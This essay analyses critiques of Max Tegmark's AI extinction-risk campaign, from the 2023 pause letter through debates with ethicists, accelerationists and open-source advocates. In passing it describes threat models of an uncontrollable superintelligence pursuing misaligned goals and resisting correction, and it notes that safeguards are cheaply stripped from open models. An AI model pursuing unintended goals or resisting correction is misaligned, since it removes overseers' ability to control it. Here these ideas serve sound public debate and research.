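# Critiques of Max Tegmark's campaigning on AI extinction risk, from AI ethicists and accelerationists

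## The pause letter of March 2023 and the objection that it distracts from present harms

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who researches artificial intelligence and campaigns for limits on it. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful new technologies, and he is its president. That year, according to the think tank Brookings, he joined the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in warning publicly that people might be unable to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Tegmark most fears human extinction, which he expects would be a side effect of a very capable machine pursuing goals that differ from ours.

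Tegmark's campaign reached a mass audience in March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It warned that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety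 research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

Two groups that agree on little else have opposed the campaign ever since. AI ethicists study the harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploited labour, misinformation and the concentration of power, and they say that Tegmark draws attention away from it. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible because they think delay will lead to avoidable deaths and lost wealth. They and advocates of open-source AI, who want models that anyone can download and change, say that Tegmark spreads unfounded fear that will benefit a few large companies or China. Ethicists objected within days of the letter, including some whose work FLI had cited.

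### The authors in the footnote

FLI supported the letter's opening sentence with a footnote citing twelve works. The first was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote it with the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google and left in dispute. According to TIME, Google said that Gebru resigned and that it fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct.

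The four published a joint reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In the passages that appear in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with "a number of recommendations", such as watermarking, and said they had made some of them themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. By hype they meant language that exaggerates what automated systems can do and describes them as if they were people, such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". They argued that such language leads people to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They traced it to FLI's longtermism, a concern for the far future that they thought came at the expense of people alive now.

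The four authors also had their own list of dangers, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports: exploited workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages public information, and a concentration of power that worsens inequality. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. These remedies are closer to FLI's than the tone of the exchange suggests, since the audits, liability and watermarks on FLI's list are all instruments of transparency or accountability. However, FLI's list omits labour practices, and the four authors did not ask for a pause. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell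 (2024) gave more detail on the remedies, which included rigorous measurement of data, models and whole systems, due diligence and foresight by developers, and disclosure.

The two sides also agreed that companies could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Gebru told the Guardian in May 2023 that "companies are not just going to self-regulate" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). A month earlier, Tegmark (2023) had written in his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that industry had "collectively proven itself incapable to self-regulate".

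In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. Mitchell also said that the letter took questionable ideas as given and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company". His reply addresses the suspicion that Musk wanted to slow a competitor,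 but it doesn't answer Mitchell's objection, since a donor can favour an organisation's priorities without writing its letters.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the use of her work. She and B. S. Bucknall had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that present and near-future AI systems could worsen existential threats from other sources, such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters, adding that important non-existential risks do not get "Hollywood-level attention".

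Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, and that a citation claims the cited author's support for only one sentence, not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule about citation, but it does not help much here, because the sentence FLI cited them for begins "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". "Stochastic Parrots" denied that AI had human-competitive intelligence, and Dori-Hacohen's point was that AI can pose risks without it.

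### How the distraction argument works

The objection predates the letter. One of the scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mentioned Tegmark's book on AI as a source of "wonderful stories" that are easy to talk about, but doubted that the most vivid stories described the greatest risk. After March 2023 the objection became common. Fortune (2023) reported that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the week of the letter that it dwelt on speculative threats and did nothing about careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data. That is too strong, since the letter also asked for watermarks and liability. But its central demand, the pause, would have left every existing product running, as FLI confirmed in its FAQ.

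Critics argue that attention and political effort are limited, so talk of extinction leaves less of both for addressing present harms. They also say that this talk excuses the firms that build and sell the machines, because it treats the machines as the agents, and that it advertises the product, because a machine that might end the world must be impressive.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. What does not follow is that the attention must come out of the share that present harms would have had. It could come from subjects that have nothing to do with AI, and alarm about one danger of a technology can make people more alert to its other dangers. FLI took roughly this line in the FAQ. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage as "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms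 control on autonomous weapons, and said that the challenges were not mutually exclusive. (It has since campaigned on some present harms directly, including those from AI companion apps.)

In his TIME essay Tegmark gave a different answer. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, and the public response to the plot of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which celebrity gossip and lobbying defeat a workable plan to deflect one. He listed more than a dozen present or near-term harms and supported "more focus on all of them". But he wrote that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from those harms is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He argued that the other risks "will stop mattering" if everyone dies.

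The FAQ denies that there is a trade-off, while the asteroid comparison implies that any trade-off is worth accepting. The comparison only persuades someone who already believes the risk is real. Tegmark cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and anyone who accepts that figure, or even a tenth of it, should find his conclusion hard to resist. Gebru and her co-authors do not accept the figure and called the apocalypse "fantasized". This part of the dispute is therefore about the size of the risk, and arguing over distraction will not settle it.

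Tegmark also turned the charge around, writing that people hear so little about superintelligence compared with jobs or bias because tech companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding. His example was a statement by past and present presidents of the largest AI society, which endorsed work on a long list of AI risks but left out superintelligence. There is some truth in this, but fear of regulation did not keep the companies' leaders quiet. In the same essay, he quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". Five weeks later, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

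Those signatures became the ethicists' strongest evidence. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender used them in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that corporate labs produce research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while people face wrongful arrest, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They were criticizing the labs and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the article does not mention FLI. Their argument depends on a company benefiting from grand claims about its product, but FLI sells no AI and was asking the companies to stop. A critic's warning can still promote a product, however, and FLI took the charge seriously enough to answer it. It replied that AI systems were already competitive with people at many tasks and that artificial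 general intelligence (AGI), competitive with the best humans at almost any task, was possible "and sooner than many expected", though it acknowledged that it might be wrong. FLI's expectation has held up better than Hanna and Bender's confidence that language models cannot reason.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out the distraction charge as premises and a conclusion. It tests whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort from present harms. The hype and investment of 2023 clearly existed, but the claim that talk of existential risk caused them is weak, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then brought the worry. According to the paper, some distraction is still possible when talk of AI risk is very abstract, concerns only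 systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. Tegmark's writing meets the first two conditions in places, but not the third, unless one counts the remark that other risks would stop mattering.

On the remaining step, treating machines as agents, the ethicists have a better case than FLI's replies allow. FLI did name the labs as the ones racing, ask for liability, and write that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Tegmark's argument also does not need conscious machines; he compares them to a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous whether or not anyone thinks it has goals. But he is notably gentle with the people in charge. He wrote that he believed the leaders of AGI companies "have the best intentions" and that no player could pause alone. In an interview that spring he blamed the race on Moloch, the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem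 *Howl* that some writers use as a name for destructive competition. Gebru and her co-authors described the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Tegmark thus presents the companies as trapped, while their statement presents them as choosing to race. Either view is compatible with wanting regulation, but they suggest different people to hold to account.

### Does alarm about extinction displace other concerns?

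The claim that extinction talk takes attention from present harms can be tested, but for two years both sides mostly just asserted their view. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would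 be.

The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. A smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third study, which was the largest, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

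The second study found some evidence of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop, only a rise of 0.11 that was well within chance. It is fair to treat the drop as noise, but the paper's title is firmer than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi say that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in comments for the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

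The experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read five headlines. Participants could rate every danger highly, so the ratings do not show what happens when someone has to choose between dangers, as editors, ministers and foundations constantly do. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. The finding is evidence against distraction in individual minds, but it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Kapoor, Narayanan, Hanna and Bender were mostly worried about institutions.

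The evidence about institutions is patchier, but there is some from the months after the letter. President Biden's executive order on AI, at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that month that extinction talk shifts resources and "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a few days after the order, looks more like what the ethicists feared. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other forums were already handling those subjects. GZERO Media judged that Biden's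 order did more about immediate problems than the Bletchley declaration. If extinction risk did push other subjects off the international agenda, it did not do so for long. According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from it by the Paris summit of 2025.

Funding for work on current harms also rose after the letter. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000; in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's grant to DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023 too.

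Alarm about extinction does not seem to have deprived the field of support, but this evidence is limited. ChatGPT had already raised interest in every question about AI, and nobody can observe how much the ethicists would have received in 2023 without the letter. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in August may reflect priorities from before March. And grants to a handful of organisations are a poor guide to government research budgets, or to how legislators divide the limited time they have for AI.

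For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked people why they had signed the letter. They wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter, and wanted to talk about misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators in Kenya worked for tiny wages and without psychological support, a concern much like those in the DAIR statement. Some did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

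The sample is small and self-selected, and it leans towards MIT, where FLI's president teaches. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the letter's supporters did not care about present harms. It also partly supports the ethicists. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger", but hardly anyone heard him say so in the spring of 2023. Struckman and Kupiec point out that only a few famous signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, had their opinions reach the public.

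## The objections of investors and open-source advocates, 2023 and 2024

Vardi signed the pause letter because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market, but Marc Andreessen thinks the market is the right place for it. Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published a long accelerationist essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Two leading AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, also oppose Tegmark, but they accept regulation of AI products and mainly want models to stay open for anyone to download.

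### Andreessen on goals, motives and lost lives

Andreessen links to a New York Times report on the pause letter in a passage about "bizarre and extreme restrictions", but he does not name Tegmark. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill us a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

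Andreessen's toaster comparison is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to become conscious and angry, but not to Tegmark, whose heat-seeking missile analogy already allowed that the machine might want nothing. The toaster comparison was weak in 2023, and the behavior of AI systems since then has made it harder to defend. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI tutors as infinitely patient and compassionate a few pages before insisting that the machines are only code.

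Andreessen's complaint about evidence is better. He asks what hypothesis the worriers are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Nobody can run the experiment on extinction itself. Researchers can test parts of the story, such as whether trained systems pursue goals that their designers did not intend or resist correction, and a run of negative results ought to make Tegmark less worried. But FLI had no good answer on the danger zone, since it had never said how much computation was too much. (The claim that AI will save the world is not easy to falsify in advance either.)

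Andreessen also questions the motives of those who call for AI regulation, using an idea from economics. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from the ban. For him, the Baptists are people who really believe that AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the "too big to fail" banks grew even larger.

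Andreessen counts paid researchers as bootleggers too, including anyone with the job title "AI ethicist". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" side by side among the names of a campaign against technology, which puts Gebru and Tegmark in the same camp. But if being paid discredits researchers' opinions, Andreessen's investments discredit his own. According to TIME, his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He concedes that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits.

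The danger Andreessen takes most seriously is that China will win "global AI dominance" and export its methods of controlling a population. His remedy is for the West to build as fast as it can. But elsewhere in the essay he claims that AI is like air and that no government could contain it, in which case a lead would not last long. Tegmark gave his answer in a statement to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). He wrote that even a country that "wins" the race to uncontrollable AI risks losing its stability, its security and possibly the species. Whether he is right depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. Andreessen assumes it could, while Tegmark defines superintelligence as AI that "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled" and so assumes what he needed to argue.

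In the manifesto, Andreessen also objected on moral grounds, writing, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A Fortune columnist (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

Andreessen counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but not those it might prevent, and for a short pause the deaths caused would be a small share of the population. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would one day prevent all of those deaths and that a six-month pause would delay that day by six months, the pause would cause 30 million deaths, or just under 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive. It would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the probability of extinction by more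 than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of about 0.04 points would be enough. A ten-year ban would need to cut the risk by 7.5 points on the generous assumption. Nobody knows how much either measure would reduce the risk, or whether it would reduce it at all.

Tegmark also told the Senate that narrow tools and controllable general-purpose systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived, without the dangerous systems. This claim, which he attributed to unnamed experts, was bold given that nobody knew what larger models would be able to do.

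Both men cited nuclear power as a warning. Andreessen argued that excessive caution had stifled a clean source of energy. Tegmark blamed weak oversight for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the resulting backlash for stopping new American plants for more than 30 years. Reactor orders had already slumped before the accident, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Tegmark published his argument on 24 October, eight days after the manifesto, for a Senate forum at which Andreessen was due to be a star guest, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

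### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against them with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots").

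The motion suited Tegmark and Bengio because it was about whether a threat existed and set no minimum probability. Bengio argued that language models had improved faster than most researchers expected, which left less time to prepare. Tegmark stressed how much damage a failure could do. Melanie Mitchell called the extinction scenarios ungrounded speculation and argued that a truly intelligent machine would know what we wanted. LeCun said that people would not be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, a point he repeated to the Financial Times that autumn. In remarks that appear in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, he said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

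Melanie Mitchell conflates knowing what someone wants with caring about it. Humans know that their sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, yet they use contraception. A machine could likewise understand its makers' wishes and pursue something else. This shows only that a clever machine could be dangerous, not that engineers are likely to build one. The weakness in LeCun's confidence in engineers is that he assumes they will recognise an uncontrollable system before they switch it on, and that competition will not tempt them to try.

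LeCun also asked Tegmark why he wasn't worried that some of the students in his nuclear physics class could be "baby Hitlers". This is a good question about restricting knowledge, but a downloaded model is a working system, not just knowledge. A physics student would still need uranium to build a bomb.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards a clear majority still supported it, but LeCun and Melanie Mitchell won under the rules because their side had gained 4% of the vote, as Global Nerdy reported. The electronic voting failed at the end and the organisers collected votes by email, so such a small shift may reflect who replied.

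### Do half of AI researchers fear extinction?

Critics also attacked the survey Tegmark cited in his TIME essay, in which half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. They said only 162 people had answered the question, about 4% of those the organisers had contacted. Tegmark replied that the margin of error was 50%/√162, or about 4 percentage points.

His arithmetic is right, but it covers only random sampling error. If the n people who answer are a random sample, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1−p)/n). With p at one half and n at 162, this is 0.5/√162, or 3.9 points. Pollsters usually double it to get a 95% margin, which would give nearly 8 points. The formula doesn't account for any difference between the people who answered and those who chose not to.

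If the critics' figure is right, 4% of the people contacted answered. If half of those see a risk of at least 10%, they make up 2% of everyone contacted. The views of the other 96% are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

Those limits are a little too wide. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey in 2022, got replies from 738 people, about 17% of those it contacted, and put this question to a random subset of them. About 13% of those contacted therefore took part but never saw the question, and because the subset was random, the margin of error accounts for them. The other 83% did not reply, which gives limits of roughly 9% and 91%. Nobody believes either extreme, but if only 30% of the researchers who did not reply saw a risk that high, the true share would be about a third, and a 4-point margin of error would not reflect that.

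The wording mattered too. The question asked about humans failing to control AI, causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Tegmark shortened to extinction. The median answer was 10%. Another random group answered a broader question about AI causing such an outcome in any way, and their median was 5%, although the broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one. This inconsistency suggests that even people who answer such questions carefully are partly guessing.

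*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the medians were again 5% or 10%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so the views of most are unknown. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the earlier one as a fluke of its 162 responses. "Half" matches only the top of the 38% to 51% range, and "more than a third" would have been safer.

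In October 2023 LeCun also called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up. He said they either did not believe in the extinction risk or trusted engineers to make AI safe, but he had no survey of them. Grace and her colleagues' results are consistent with a majority putting the risk below 10%, but a researcher who puts it at 5% hardly agrees with LeCun.

### Ng and LeCun on open models

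Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep-learning research team Google Brain and has taught AI to a very large online audience, sees no realistic path from AI to human extinction. In the weeks after the pause letter, he and LeCun discussed online why the pause was a bad idea. By the autumn he worried most that lobbyists would use the fear of extinction to push for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and he called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

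Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, replied that Ng's "conspiracy theory" did not fit the fact that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. DailyAI reported both exchanges. Hinton's departure and Tegmark's warnings about superintelligence in 2014 show that the fear is not just a product of corporate strategy. A company can still make use of a fear that others sincerely hold, and that version of Ng's charge is much harder to dismiss.

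Ng wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and argues that the law should regulate the bomb. He held the same position in February 2025, when he wrote during the Paris AI summit that he would rather talk about "responsible AI" than "AI safety", because harm depends on how people apply the technology. The comparison works well for most of today's harms, but less well for a general-purpose model, which anyone can redirect to a harmful use with a few typed instructions and little further engineering.

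On 29 October 2023, days before the British summit at Bletchley Park, Tegmark told Yann LeCun on X that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for realising that the case for existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that it was Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic who were doing "massive corporate lobbying", while "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research. If they succeeded, he warned, a few companies in the United States and China would control AI platforms, and through them what everyone reads and sees. LeCun added that he had already made plenty of arguments against the doomsday scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

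Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain, NBC Chicago reported. Altman also denied the charge, according to Gizmodo. LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest as well. It gave away its Llama models and could hope to make them a standard platform, as Google had done with Android on phones. The Decoder argued that LeCun was eminent enough to work anywhere and that his views were his own, which seems fair. DAIR had made his point about concentrated power in March, in very different language.

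Tegmark maintained that whether AI could kill everyone was a separate question from whether models should be open. The two questions are logically separate, but he had linked them politically himself. In September he had said that "dangerous technology should not be open source", and five days before the exchange he had asked the Senate for limits on publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. LeCun accused him of supplying ammunition to people who wanted restrictions on open models, though Tegmark was openly asking for some himself.

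His reason was that publication is irreversible. A company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, gave the opposing reasons to the Senate in December in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He wrote that open code lets a worldwide community find and fix flaws, and that academics who cannot afford to train large models need open ones to study. The second reason is strong. The first applies less well to AI models than to ordinary software, because a programmer can read code, but nobody can understand a model just by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Casado claimed that recent advances had "now solved" this problem, but it remained unsolved. Tegmark, who researches it at MIT, had told the same series of Senate forums in October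 that much work remained before anyone could reliably understand even current systems.

### Who would gain from the rules?

Tegmark's Senate statement lists the rules he wanted, which makes the charge of regulatory capture easier to test. Developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, and of narrow systems for high-risk uses, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. They would have to prove that the system was suitable, and the licence would set any limits on releasing its weights. Anyone who bought or rented large amounts of computing power, or conducted a large training run, would have to register. A new federal authority would oversee general-purpose AI, and developers would be liable for the harm their systems caused.

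Part of Tegmark's list matched what a large firm might want. Altman had himself proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. A large firm can afford the extra lawyers a licence requires, but licensing can keep a small rival out of the market, and Casado warned that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit it. The firms also had a motive to keep rivals out. DailyAI quotes an admission in a leaked Google memo that open models were faster, cheaper to adapt and "pound-for-pound more capable". The rest of Tegmark's list is hard to explain as a favour to the firms. He wanted them to pay for the damage they did and to receive no licence for superintelligence, which he said was their stated goal. By December the firms were also lobbying on opposite sides over open models, according to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023).

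The dispute turned to a specific bill in February 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. FLI supported it, as did Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Andreessen Horowitz, Ng and LeCun. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

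The big companies opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that they used fear of extinction to get regulation. The bill would have exempted almost all start-ups, because hardly any could spend $100 million on a single model. But it did not require a licence, which is the part of Tegmark's 2023 Senate proposal that would best protect an incumbent. The companies' opposition is therefore better evidence that the bill did not serve their interests than that the Senate proposal did not. OpenAI also said it preferred federal rules, so its opposition to a state law does not prove that it opposed regulation in general.

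The open-source advocates had a more specific grievance. Muffett's *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reproduces a post in which LeCun described a chain of reasoning that leads from "AI is likely to kill us all", through kill switches and eternal liability for developers, to a ban on open source. SB 1047 did not go that far. The amended bill no longer required developers to shut down copies outside their control, and it shifted responsibility for an adapted model to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting it. Below that sum, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with the model. Stripping the safeguards out of an open model is cheap, and nobody knew how to prevent it. A small firm building on Llama would have had no new duties, but Meta might have decided that the next Llama was too risky to give away.

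By 2026 the large firms looked more like Andreessen's bootleggers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Yet in July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI added its name later.

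## The charge that the campaign rests on longtermism and TESCREAL ideas, 2023 to 2025

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group Andreessen with Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI with Tegmark, and Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest known donor. Andreessen, in his manifesto, had put Gebru and Tegmark in the same camp.

TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements. Torres, a former longtermist, described them at a 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically. Extropians were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses us, and cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer it. Rationalists train themselves to reason better, and effective altruists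 try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily or decisively in what we do now.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because the same people were often involved in several of the movements it names. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

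Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on it do not hold them. They apply this argument to those who warn about AGI as well. Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" look forward to the same future of immortal digital people spread through space, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres prefer AI with a well-defined purpose, because nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This is close to the preference for narrow tools that Tegmark expressed to the Senate in 2023.

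The paper makes a historical claim about eugenics, a sociological claim about who funds AI and the warnings about it, and a moral claim about what the promise of a paradise might excuse. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some apply to Tegmark better than others.

### The link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second developed alongside genetic engineering, and its supporters hope to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Julian Huxley, the biologist who named it, was also president of the British Eugenics Society, as Boyle (2023) reports in *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*.

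That connection is real, but it concerns only the idea's origin. Galton also gave statisticians the concept of correlation, and nobody thinks worse of researchers who use it to detect algorithmic bias.

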